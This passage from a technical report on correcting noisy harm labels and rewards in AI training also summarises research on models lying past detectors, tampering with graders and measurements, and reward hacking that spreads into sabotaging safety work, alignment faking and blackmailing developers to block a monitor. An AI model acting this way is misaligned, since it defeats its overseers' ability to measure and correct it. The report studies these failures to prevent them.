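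A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped as well. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought the rate of lying close to zero, while under the weakest penalties about 90% of answers were undetected lies. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty, and a second detector that isn't used in training.

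The 75% threshold comes from one dataset and one detector, in an experiment that built in the raters' preference for unnoticed lies, so it may not hold elsewhere. With a more powerful scoring model in training, the trained models generally lied more at the same detector sensitivity. A more capable system might therefore need a better detector to stay honest.

### Tampering with the measurement

A system can also create a blind spot, rather than find one, through *measurement tampering*, which means interfering with sensors, logs or tests so that they show a good result. The sensitivity of the labels can then fall to zero for every kind of harm at once. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger and colleagues created four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether an outcome occurred. The task was to distinguish cases where the outcome occurred from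 cases where tampering made all the measurements falsely indicate that it had. Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but were far from perfect.

Researchers later tested whether training would lead models to tamper with their rewards. Anthropic studied, in a controlled setting, how a model that learns to exploit loopholes in its task could go on to tamper with its own reward. Gupta and Joshi describe more recent experiments in which a model could overwrite the program that graded it. In one of these, the model first tried to tamper, failed, and stopped for a while. It later tried again and succeeded, and eventually it tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. A developer who sees tampering stop during training therefore can't assume that it won't resume. Tampering developed most readily when the model could earn little reward honestly.

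A model can also learn to tamper from data it sees before reinforcement learning. In another experiment, six models first learned from transcripts of other models' work, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Of eight models that had not seen such transcripts, two learned to tamper, and their performance levelled off. An auditor who samples a few hundred transcripts could easily dismiss a rate of 1.2% as negligible.

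### When rewarded cheating spreads

The errors described so far affect the behaviour that the labels misjudge, but rewarding the wrong act can also change how a system behaves more widely. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in very different situations. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. In this report's terms, each rewarded cheat was a missed harm, because the grader had recorded a broken rule as a success.

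Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. They measured its behaviour in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop its developers from introducing a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose as cheating took hold during training. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed.

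When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. This is probably because a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, and a model with permission to cheat hasn't broken one. Giving permission may not work for every model, since another team that tried to reproduce the effect found no measurable benefit.

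Giving the model the same idea before training didn't work. Jose and Stastny trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and held that view when challenged, but after learning to cheat, it misbehaved more than models without this preparation. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined misbehaviour scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

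These experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn, and the resulting models cheated on nearly every task. The results therefore don't show how much misbehaviour would follow if labels missed only a few violations among many thousands. Still, they give auditors a reason to trace missed harms that involve deliberate rule-breaking before accidental ones, even when the accidents are more common.

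## Correcting the training signal when the error rates are known

If an audit has measured the labels' sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, and both are about the same for every action, a developer can undo the shift in accepted risk by moving the limit or by changing the values that training uses. Both methods correct for the average error rates without repairing individual labels, so they can fail when the error rates differ greatly between cases.

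### Moving the limit

The easiest correction leaves the labels alone. A true risk produces a reported risk of f + (s − f) × true risk, so the developer can put the intended limit through the same formula:

**threshold to set = f + (s − f) × intended threshold.**

A budget of d true violations over H labelled steps becomes a recorded budget of fH + (s − f)d. A penalty needs two changes. The price of a recorded harm rises from λ to λ / (s − f), and every labelled step earns a refund of f times the new price, which cancels the average cost of false alarms. With the running example's labels (s = 0.6 and f = 0.01), the settings are:

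| Intended limit | Setting to use |
|---|---|
| Block at a true risk of 5% | 3.95% |
| Block at a true risk of 50% | 30.5% |
| 10 true violations in 1,000 steps | 15.9 recorded violations |
| 50 true violations in 1,000 steps | 39.5 recorded violations |
| Penalty of 50 for each true harm | 84.7 for each recorded harm, with a refund of 0.85 for each labelled step |

Moving the classifier's threshold is enough if the error is nondifferential and the classifier accurately predicts how often a case gets a harm label. Cases then rank in the same order by reported risk as by true risk, so with enough data, a classifier trained on corrected labels would block the same cases as the existing one with its threshold moved. The developer doesn't have to retrain the classifier and can move the threshold again after the next audit.

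Small errors in f matter more when the risk limit is low. To block at a true risk of 1%, the developer would set the threshold at 1.59%. If f is actually 1.5% rather than the assumed 1%, the filter will start blocking at a true risk of 0.15%.

Moving a single limit also doesn't work when a dataset mixes labels of different quality, such as a robot's bumper records and reports from warehouse staff. In that case, the developer has to correct the labels before combining them.

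### Correcting each label

Let z be 1 if a case has a harm label and 0 if it doesn't. The correction replaces z with

**corrected label = (z − f) / (s − f).**

Among harmless cases, z averages f, so subtracting f brings their average to 0. Among harmful cases, z averages s, so subtracting f leaves an average of s − f, and dividing by s − f makes it 1. The corrected label therefore averages 1 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones, just as a perfect label would.

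In the running example, a harm label becomes 0.99 / 0.59 = 1.678 and a harmless label becomes −0.01 / 0.59 = −0.017. A harmful case is labeled harmful 60% of the time and harmless 40% of the time, so its average value is 0.6 × 1.678 − 0.4 × 0.017 = 1. A harmless case is labeled harmful 1% of the time and harmless 99% of the time, so its average value is 0. Over all 10,000 episodes, the 218 harm labels add up to 365.8 and the 9,782 harmless labels to −165.8, which gives the true total of 200.

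These values look odd because no episode contains 1.68 harms. The extra 0.68 makes up for harms that the labels missed elsewhere, and the small negative values offset the false alarms. Limiting the values to the range from 0 to 1 restores the original labels.

The correction applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to one case at a time, so each source's labels can be corrected with that source's own s and f. For example, the bumper might have a sensitivity of 0.6 and staff reports a sensitivity of 0.9.

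### The cost in data

Subtracting f doesn't affect the variance of the labels, but dividing by J = s − f multiplies it by 1/J². That factor is 2.9 when J is 0.59, 11 when J is 0.3 and 100 when J is 0.1. The number of cases needed for a given precision grows by roughly the same factor.

When harm is rare, false alarms further increase the number of episodes needed to estimate the harm rate. With perfect labels and a true risk of 2%, the variance of one label is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The running example's corrected labels have a variance of 0.0218 × 0.9782 / 0.59² = 0.0613, so the estimate takes about 3.1 times as many episodes as with perfect labels. Labels with s = 0.69 and f = 0.10 have the same J, but the estimate would take about 15 times as many episodes as with perfect labels because far more harmless cases are marked as harmful. These figures assume the developer knows s and f exactly.

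The correction improves the scale of the harm estimates, which matters when training weighs harm against reward or compares it with a limit. It adds no information about which cases are harmful. When a developer compares two actions, dividing by J enlarges the true difference and the random error by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell which action is worse.

Averaging also doesn't help with a kind of harm that appears only once or twice in the data. If it appears once, there is a 40% chance that the labels missed it, in which case the corrected value is −0.017. If it appears three times, there is still a 6% chance that the labels missed it every time.

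### Correcting a classifier's loss

A classifier learns by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to correct the loss itself. In the notation used here, Menon and colleagues give the corrected loss for a case labelled harmful as

[(1 − f) × loss if harmful − (1 − s) × loss if harmless] / (s − f),

and for a case labelled harmless as

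[s × loss if harmless − f × loss if harmful] / (s − f).

With the running example's rates, a harm label contributes 1.68 times the loss for "harmful" minus 0.68 times the loss for "harmless". The corrected loss is called *unbiased* because, averaged over the errors in the labels, it equals the loss that correct labels would give. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) points out that the need to know the error rates is the main obstacle in practice.

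The negative weight can leave the corrected loss with no lower limit. Suppose the original loss is the usual one for classifiers, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a case has a harm label and the classifier predicts harm with 99% probability, the corrected loss is −3.1. At 99.9% it is −4.7. A model large enough to memorise its data can keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain of every harm label, including the false alarms.

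*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) avoids negative weights by using the probability that a case is truly harmful given its label. In the running example, a harm label would count as 55% harmful and 45% harmless. The paper reports that this significantly outperformed the unbiased loss in practice. With only one label per case, however, the approach narrows the range of predicted risks. A certainly harmful case would get a prediction of about 33% and a perfectly safe one about 1.4%, so the developer would still have to move the threshold.

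Patrini and colleagues extended the unbiased loss to any number of classes, which would allow labels such as "harmless", "minor" and "severe". They put the error rates in a matrix with a row for each true class and a column for each label. For the running example it is:

| | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmless | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Truly harmful | 0.40 | 0.60 |

*Backward correction* multiplies the losses by the inverse of this matrix. With two classes this gives the unbiased loss, including its negative weights.

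*Forward correction* changes the prediction instead. The model predicts a true risk q, the matrix converts it to a predicted chance of a harm label, f + (s − f)q, and training compares that chance with the actual label. A predicted true risk of 2%, for example, becomes a 2.18% chance of a harm label. After training, the developer drops the conversion and compares q with the intended threshold. Forward correction needs no negative weights, but it has a weaker guarantee. The best possible model is the same as with correct labels, but only if the model can represent the true risks, and nothing beyond that is guaranteed.

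Patrini and colleagues tested both methods on several datasets. In one test, which closely resembles the running example, they reversed 5% of the labels in one class of film reviews and 40% in the other. For harm labels, this would mean f = 0.05 and s = 0.6. The table shows the percentage of test cases classified correctly. The methods used the true error rates in every row except the last, where the researchers calculated the rates from some images that people had relabelled.

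| Test | No added errors | Errors, no correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, simpler model | 86.7 | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 87.8 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |
| Photographs, 60% of labels reversed in some classes | 90.1 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| Clothing1M, naturally occurring errors | | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

The corrections recovered most of the lost accuracy when the researchers had added the errors themselves. Estimating the error rates from the faulty labels often gave worse results, lowering forward correction's score for the simpler film-review model from 80.9% to 73.0%.

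On Clothing1M, a set of a million images with labels of uneven quality, the best correction gained less than 1 point. A likely reason is that the errors depend on the image. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes a statistical test that rejected the assumption that errors in this dataset are independent of the individual image. Training on only 50,000 images with carefully checked labels gave 75.2% accuracy, much better than training on the million images with correction. The best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million images with forward correction and then continuing on the 50,000. A developer who has a large audit should therefore train on the audited cases as well as use them to estimate s and f.

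### Corrected rewards in reinforcement learning

When a grader rewards the answers it approves, the corrected reward is 1 minus the corrected harm label. In the running example, an approved answer receives 1.017 and a rejected answer receives −0.678, so harmless answers average 1 and harmful ones average 0.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that correcting the rewards has no effect by itself in standard GRPO. The correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO cancels both changes when it subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's spread. If the grader approves six of eight answers, the advantages are 0.58 and −1.73 with or without the correction. They therefore replace the divisor with an estimate of the spread that error-free rewards would have had, which they get by calculating the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting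 the part that the grader's errors contribute.

They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the spread. The table gives some of their results as the percentage of test problems solved, with the grader's errors translated into harm terms. For the first four rows, they added random errors to a correct grader, and for the last two they used existing reward models as graders.

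| Model and task | s | f | Correct grader | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, school maths | 0.90 | 0.20 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, school maths | 0.60 | 0.50 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 0.90 | 0.20 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, harder maths | 0.70 | 0.40 | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, school maths | 0.98 | 0.39 | | 52.5 | 59.2 |
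| Qwen3-0.6B, programming | 0.47 | 0.23 | | 9.0 | 10.5 |

The correction helped in every row, but on the harder maths problems it recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

The reason the correction helped is also less clear than it seems. In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group's average cancels every part of the correction except the division by J. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so their correction multiplied every advantage by the same number. This has much the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so uncorrected training with a weaker penalty might have gained as much. An effectively weaker penalty would also help explain why the corrected Llama model scored higher than the one trained with a correct grader, which El Mansouri and colleagues attribute to a regularising effect of the correction.

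The results for standard GRPO give a rough idea of how much chance matters. Correcting the rewards without changing the divisor should leave training unchanged, but it lowered the score from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and raised it from 72.4% to 73.1% with another. If the two procedures are mathematically the same, the 3.7-point drop must come from chance or from some detail of the software, though El Mansouri and colleagues take it as evidence that the new divisor is necessary. The drop is larger than the full correction's gains over uncorrected training, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points.

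Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed a backward and a forward correction for rewards. The forward version needs only the rate at which the grader rejects correct answers, which corresponds to f. One rate can be enough because, without the division in the basic formula, z − f averages zero for harmless answers and J for harmful ones. A penalty based on z − f therefore pushes in the right direction even if s is unknown, though the strength of the push is wrong. Cai and colleagues report that both versions improved on uncorrected training in maths, and that models learned faster with the forward version, which also remained stable with more errors. They kept the estimate of f up to date during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based grader had rejected.

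Sensitivity needs updating too. In the earlier example, where training removed the visible harms first, overall sensitivity fell from 0.82 to 0.35. A correction that still used 0.82 would count each remaining harm as 0.35 / 0.82, or 0.43 of a harm on average, making the penalty less than half as strong as intended.

### Corrected preference losses

For preference labels, the simplest assumption is that each one has the same chance ε of being the wrong way round. J is then (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased correction to direct preference optimization (DPO). Their method, rDPO, uses the loss

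[(1 − ε) × loss for the pair as labelled − ε × loss for the pair reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

If 10% of labels are reversed, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), *adds* the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This makes a model less confident in any single label, but it shrinks the differences between answers' scores even further. With 10% of labels reversed and plenty of data, the three methods would learn these differences:

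| True difference in score | Plain DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.32 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.49 | 5 |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, rDPO needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as plain DPO needs with correct labels, where ε is the error rate. This is the same 1/J² factor as before. It is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

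They tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after randomly reversing 40% of the preference labels. The average reward was 0.99 with rDPO, the same as with correct labels, compared with 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, assuming that 10% of the labels were wrong. Training improved the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers by 51% with rDPO, 46% with plain DPO and 39% with cDPO. The Llama result is weak evidence about safety, since many of the chosen answers in the harmless part of that dataset are themselves harmful.

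*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate error rate ε for each pair, because raters are more likely to misjudge some pairs than others. Its method, FA-DPO, predicts ε from the length of the answers, how improbable their text is under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for them. It then applies a forward correction, which sets the predicted chance of seeing the label to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is truly better. A pair has no effect on training when ε is 0.5, and it trains the model towards the opposite preference when ε is higher. The method works only if these features predict the errors. Length and improbable wording might reveal a tiring comparison, but they probably won't reveal a danger that raters overlooked in a short, fluent answer.

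Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate the reliability of each rater instead. Their method resembles the Dawid–Skene method for comparing raters, with the model in training acting as an extra rater. It repeats two steps. First, it calculates the probability that each label is correct:

pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)],

where η is the rater's estimated reliability and p is again the model's probability that the labelled winner is better. Then it trains the model with these probabilities as weights and sets each rater's reliability to the average probability that the rater's labels are correct.

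Suppose a rater is 90% reliable but the model gives the rater's choice only a 5% chance of being better. The formula gives the label a 32% chance of being correct, so training mostly favors the answer the rater rejected. This helps if the rater made a mistake. But if the model has already learned to prefer dangerous answers, the method will overrule a careful rater and lower that rater's reliability score. Cao and colleagues prove that the method finds the raters' true reliability when the model's preference probabilities are already accurate, but that accuracy is hard to guarantee when the model is learning from the same raters. Adding RE-PO to four training methods raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 points, but AlpacaEval 2 tests general answer quality and doesn't show whether the models became less harmful.

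### Separate corrections for each action

A single correction can't fix a comparison between actions whose error rates differ. In the earlier example, the labels reverse the order of two actions. Each action now has 1,000 episodes, and there are no false alarms.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| True harms | 100 | 50 |
| Sensitivity | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Recorded harms | 30 | 45 |
| Corrected with the pooled sensitivity of 0.5 | 60 | 90 |
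| Corrected with each action's own sensitivity | 100 | 50 |

The pooled sensitivity is 0.5 (75 recorded harms out of 150 true ones). Dividing by it gives the correct total of 150, so the correction would pass a check of the overall harm rate. But it doubles the recorded harms for both actions, so A, the more dangerous action, still looks safer, and a system trained on the pooled correction would choose it. With separate corrections, each recorded harm counts as 3.33 harms for A and 1.11 for B, and the system would choose B.

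In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) examined data from a US programme for patients with high medical needs, where an algorithm had used the cost of care as a proxy for need. The proxy's error rates differed between patients in the programme and those outside it. Among patients outside, it had a false-alarm rate of 37% and missed 39% of those in need. Among patients in the programme, the rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision led to more spending. J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, was almost the same for both groups (0.24 and 0.23), so comparing J alone would have hidden the difference. If 30% of the enrolled patients were truly in need, the proxy would label 71% as in need. Correcting that figure with the error rates for the full population would give an impossible 136%.

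Their method uses the unbiased loss with separate error rates for each action. It also corrects for the fact that past decision-makers chose different actions in different situations. It divides the data into three parts and proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate s and f for each action from the first part.
2. Use the second part to learn how likely each action was in each situation.
3. Train on the third part, giving more weight to cases where the chosen action was unusual for the situation.

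For example, if a robot took the narrow aisle mostly when no one was in it, the third step would give more weight to the few times it went there when people were around.

The guarantee holds only if an action's error rates are the same in every situation, the data include everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and every action had some chance of being chosen in every situation. Robots that follow fixed rules often violate the last condition.

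In a simulation with 60,000 cases, the labels missed 40% of bad outcomes under one action and made no errors under the other. Guerdan and colleagues measured how accurately different models predicted outcomes under the first action:

| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Faulty labels, ignoring the action | 54.2% |
| Faulty labels, separate model for the action | 51.4% |
| Correct labels, ignoring the action | 61.6% |
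| Both corrections, estimated error rates | 69.1% |
| Both corrections, true error rates | 73.7% |
| Correct labels for every case under that action | 77.1% |

Solving only one of the two problems left most of the error in place. Label correction isn't always worthwhile, though. When missed outcomes and false alarms both had a rate of 20%, the separate model reached 75.1% without label correction, compared with 72.5% with both corrections. Equal error rates don't move a 50% threshold, so label correction added variance for no benefit, though a system with a 5% threshold would still need it.

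A developer can't separately audit each action of a system that has thousands of them. A practical compromise is to group actions by what causes the labeling errors, such as whether a camera covers the area, and audit each group. But if an area has no sensor at all, s and f are both zero there, so J is zero and the formula divides by zero. No correction can recover the actual harm from labels with a J of zero, so the developer has to add a sensor, find another source of labels or keep the system out of that area.

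### Why a correction failed on wrong reference answers

Zhu and Kang tested whether published changes to GRPO could compensate for wrong reference answers in maths. With half of the answers wrong, none of the five methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all remained 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO trained on correct answers. Four of the methods change how training selects answers or how it scales and limits its updates, and don't use error rates. The fifth, the forward correction from Cai and colleagues, failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

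The correction did no better on the database questions with human mistakes. Models trained with it on the original answers were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it gave significantly worse results than plain GRPO on the same faulty data.

The failed assumption was that errors affect each answer independently and at the same rate. A wrong reference answer causes the same errors every time, which can make J negative for that question. Suppose half of the questions have correct references, so J is 1 for them. On the other half, the grader rejects every right answer (f = 1) and approves 40% of the wrong ones (s = 0.6), so J is −0.4. If both halves produce similar numbers of right and wrong answers, the average J is 0.3.

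| | Correct reference | Wrong reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal before correction (J) | 1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| After dividing by the average J | 3.3 | −1.3 | 1 |

The corrected average is 1, as the theory predicts, but training still pushes the model towards the wrong answer on half of the questions, and does so more strongly than without the correction. A forward correction omits the division, but it also applies one rule to both halves of the questions and can't reverse the signal where it is wrong. When all of Zhu and Kang's maths references were wrong, the model received 149% more reward on average than with correct ones, because the wrong references came from its own mistakes.

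In their simulations, El Mansouri and colleagues added errors to each answer independently, as their formula assumes. This probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. Before using a correction, a developer can take a sample of prompts, relabel several answers to each, and calculate J separately for each kind of prompt. Where J is below zero, removing the prompts or fixing their reference answers will help more than any correction based on the average.

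## Choosing a course when the error rates are unknown

Most corrections in the previous section need s and f. A developer who has no audit might hope to work them out from the labels, but one set of labels isn't enough. For example, two quite different situations would each produce 218 harm labels in 10,000 episodes:

| | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful episodes | 200 | 545 |
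| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0 |
| Correct harm reports | 120 | 218 |
| False alarms | 98 | 0 |
| Total harm labels | 218 | 218 |

The labels give one equation, reported risk = f + (s − f) × true risk, with three unknowns. Splitting the labels by action doesn't help, because each action adds one equation and one more unknown risk. Reported risks of 3.36% for action A and 1.59% for action B correspond to true risks of 4% and 1% in the first situation but 8.4% and 4.0% in the second.

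More data doesn't help either. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* considers a condition that affects 10% of people and a test with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9. The reported rate would be 16%, and a study of 10,000 people would only reduce the margin of error around that wrong figure to 0.7 percentage points.

Labels from three independent raters would establish the error rates, as would an audit. A developer who has neither still has several options, listed here roughly from least to most expensive. The last, however, adds little expense for a team that already planned to retrain its model.

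### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

The labels rule out some error rates. If the error is nondifferential and J is positive, the reported risk of every action lies between f and s, so f can't exceed the 1.59% reported for action B. Episodes that are certainly harmless, such as a robot driving around a locked and empty building, would reveal f directly if false alarms are equally common when people are present.

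Such limits can still leave a wide range. *Impact of and Correction for Outcome Misclassification in Cumulative Incidence Estimation* gives an example based on death certificates. Within ten years of a cancer diagnosis, 9% of patients over 85 had died with cancer recorded as the cause, and 74% had died with another cause recorded. At most 10.8% of deaths from other causes can have been misrecorded as cancer, because a higher rate would put recorded cancer deaths above 9%. If 5% of cancer deaths were recorded as other deaths and 5% of other deaths as cancer, the true figure for cancer is 5.4%. Raising the second error rate to 10%, which is still within the limit, lowers the figure to about 0.8%.

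A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation over a range of plausible error rates. Suppose that experience with similar sensors suggests a sensitivity between 0.4 and 0.8 and a false-alarm rate between 0 and 1.5%. All three columns below fit the same 218 harm labels:

| | s = 0.4, f = 0 | s = 0.6, f = 1% | s = 0.8, f = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 5.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Effective limit if the filter blocks at 5% | 12.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% |
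| Effective limit if it blocks at 4% | 10.0% | 5.1% | 3.2% |
| Effective limit if it blocks at 3% | 7.5% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Effective limit if it blocks at 2% | 5.0% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

The outer columns show the extremes, because the effective limit falls as either s or f rises. If a designer wants to accept true risks of no more than 5%, a stated threshold of 5% might allow true risks as high as 12.5%, and only a threshold of 2% keeps them within the 5% limit over the whole range.

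This analysis covers both missed harm and false alarms, but it assumes that the true rates lie inside the chosen range and are the same for every action. If the corrected risk for any action is negative, one of these assumptions is wrong.

Assuming equal error rates is the more dangerous choice. In *Potential sensitivity of bias analysis results to incorrect assumptions*, Johnson, Flanders and colleagues (2014) simulated studies of 10,000 people in which the recorded exposure had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. In some versions, both rates were 5 percentage points higher or lower among people with the disease. They then corrected the data, sometimes under the right assumption about the errors and sometimes under a wrong one. Under the right assumption, the corrected odds ratio was usually within 1% of the true value. Under wrong assumptions, it ranged from 0.18 to 2.46 times the true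 value and was always further from it than the uncorrected odds ratio.

Real data gave a similar result. Among 8,123 American women, the odds ratio between obesity and diabetes was 6.06 when weight and height were measured and 5.53 when they were self-reported. Corrections that wrongly assumed equal error rates, or a difference in the wrong direction, gave odds ratios between 7.6 and 9.4. Johnson and colleagues drew the error rates from ranges instead of fixing them, but this did not solve the problem.

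Correcting harm labels with the wrong error rates can make a comparison between actions less accurate. Suppose actions A and B both cause harm 2% of the time and the labels catch 60% of it, but the false-alarm rate is 1% for A and 1.5% for B. The reported risks are 2.18% and 2.67%, so B looks 22% more dangerous. An analyst who assumes a shared false-alarm rate of 1.25% would adjust the risks to 1.58% and 2.42%, and B would then look 53% more dangerous. The adjustment subtracts the same amount from both reported risks, so the difference between them becomes larger relative to what remains.

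A developer should repeat the analysis with error rates that favour each action in turn. If the ranking of two actions changes within the plausible range of error rates, the developer can't use the labels to choose between them. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* similarly analyses its data under both equal and unequal error rates, and finds the unequal version more informative.

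### Relabelling or discarding doubtful cases

A developer can also look for labels that are probably wrong, such as those that raters disagree on or that contradict a model's prediction. Reviewers can relabel these cases, or the developer can discard them. Discarding them takes almost no effort, but it can remove the cases that determine where the risk limit falls.

When harm is partly a matter of chance, an automatic filter for labeling mistakes can discard correct reports of harm, because a correct report of a rare harm looks just like an error. Suppose a warehouse robot's labels are all correct, and 120 of its 1,000 fast trips end in harm. A model trained on these records predicts a 12% chance of harm for a fast trip, so all 120 harm labels differ from the likelier outcome, which is no harm. If the filter discards 80 of them as probable mistakes, 40 harms remain in 920 trips, a rate of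 4.3%. If the robot is allowed to drive fast whenever the estimated risk is below 5%, it may now do so, although the true risk is 12%.

Discarding every doubtful case, whatever its label, leaves the model with clear examples of safe and dangerous behaviour but none in between, so it has to guess where the risk passes 5%. The hardest prompts in WildGuardMix, for example, had many disputed labels, but they are also the prompts from which a guard model would learn where to draw the line.

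Strict filtering can also leave little data, as it did for Kumar and colleagues. Their model still refused hardly any of the harmless prompts in a test for needless refusals, so discarding cases doesn't necessarily make a model overcautious. But they trained every model they compared on the filtered pairs, so their results don't show whether filtering helped.

A filter based on the faulty label can't remove the errors that matter. The 1.2% of tampering described earlier got into other models' training data this way. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) kept 15,599 solutions to number puzzles because they passed a test program, but some had passed only by tampering with the puzzle or the test. In another experiment, with 2,000 examples, reducing the share of cheating solutions from 20% to 5% delayed cheating in three small models. Two also cheated less in the end, but the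 third eventually cheated about 80% of the time with either share.

Near the risk limit, relabelling cases is usually better than discarding them, as long as the reviewers have better evidence than the original raters. Relabelling corrects scattered mistakes in both directions, but, like the automatic searches described earlier, it won't find a kind of harm that the labels always miss. To check whether discarding has done damage, the developer can compare each action's reported risk before and after. If the reported risk falls sharply for an action near the limit, the developer has reason to restore the discarded cases and have someone relabel them.

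### Collecting better labels

Suppose two sensors each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and their errors are independent. Recording harm when *either* sensor fires raises the sensitivity to 0.84 and the false-alarm rate to 2%. Requiring *both* to fire lowers them to 0.36 and 0.01%.

Reviewers can also work out the total harm from two sensors if they check every harm report and remove the false alarms. That leaves three unknowns, the harm rate and the sensitivity of each sensor. Suppose each sensor catches 120 real harms, and 72 of these are caught by both. The second sensor then caught 60% of the harms that the first one caught. Its 120 catches should therefore be 60% of all the harms, which makes 200 in total.

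This estimate is too low if both sensors miss the same harms, as two cameras would in the dark. The earlier check for shared blind spots also applies here. If the sensors are independent, together they should miss only about 16% of the harms that a third source, such as customers' complaints, reveals.

Recording a continuous measure, such as distance, is often better than recording only whether it crossed a limit. Suppose a robot does harm if it passes within 0.5 metres of a person, and its distance sensor has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. The sensor catches almost every pass at 0.2 metres but only 69% of those at 0.45. The label's errors therefore depend on the action even though the sensor's errors don't, and a style of driving that produces many passes just inside the limit will look safer than it is. If the log keeps the distances, the developer can average many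 passes and change the limit later.

*Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer agency (IARC), warns that dividing an imperfect continuous measure into categories can create differential error. It describes a study of silica dust and lung cancer in which the risk looked largely flat across exposure categories but rose steadily with exposure when the researchers used the continuous measure.

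The measure has to track the harm, though. Distance from an expert driver's path can be a poor measure of danger, because a small deviation towards another vehicle can be worse than a large one into an empty lane. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that plan a car's path through 151 difficult traffic scenes. The program that stayed closest to the expert's path on average added a new danger in 65% of scenes, while the one that strayed furthest did so in 51%.

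Developers can let labelers answer "unsure" so that guesses don't enter the data as firm labels. Sun and colleagues asked people whether each planned path was more dangerous than the expert's, and let them answer "not sure" when, for example, the scene could develop in several ways. The benefit disappears if the developer later counts "unsure" as harmless, and dropping those cases has the same drawbacks as discarding any other doubtful case. If one action gets far more "unsure" answers than another, its reported risk is based on the easier cases.

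**Rater training.** Three of the five raters were researchers on the project. Their labels overlapped in 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.71. The other two were less consistent, apparently because they found it hard to picture the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. The comparison suggests that task-specific knowledge helps, but it involves only five people, and the agreement figures exclude scenes that raters marked "unsure". Training mainly reduces misreadings of the task. It can also teach everyone the same mistake, which raises agreement while lowering accuracy, so the developer should test raters on cases with known answers.

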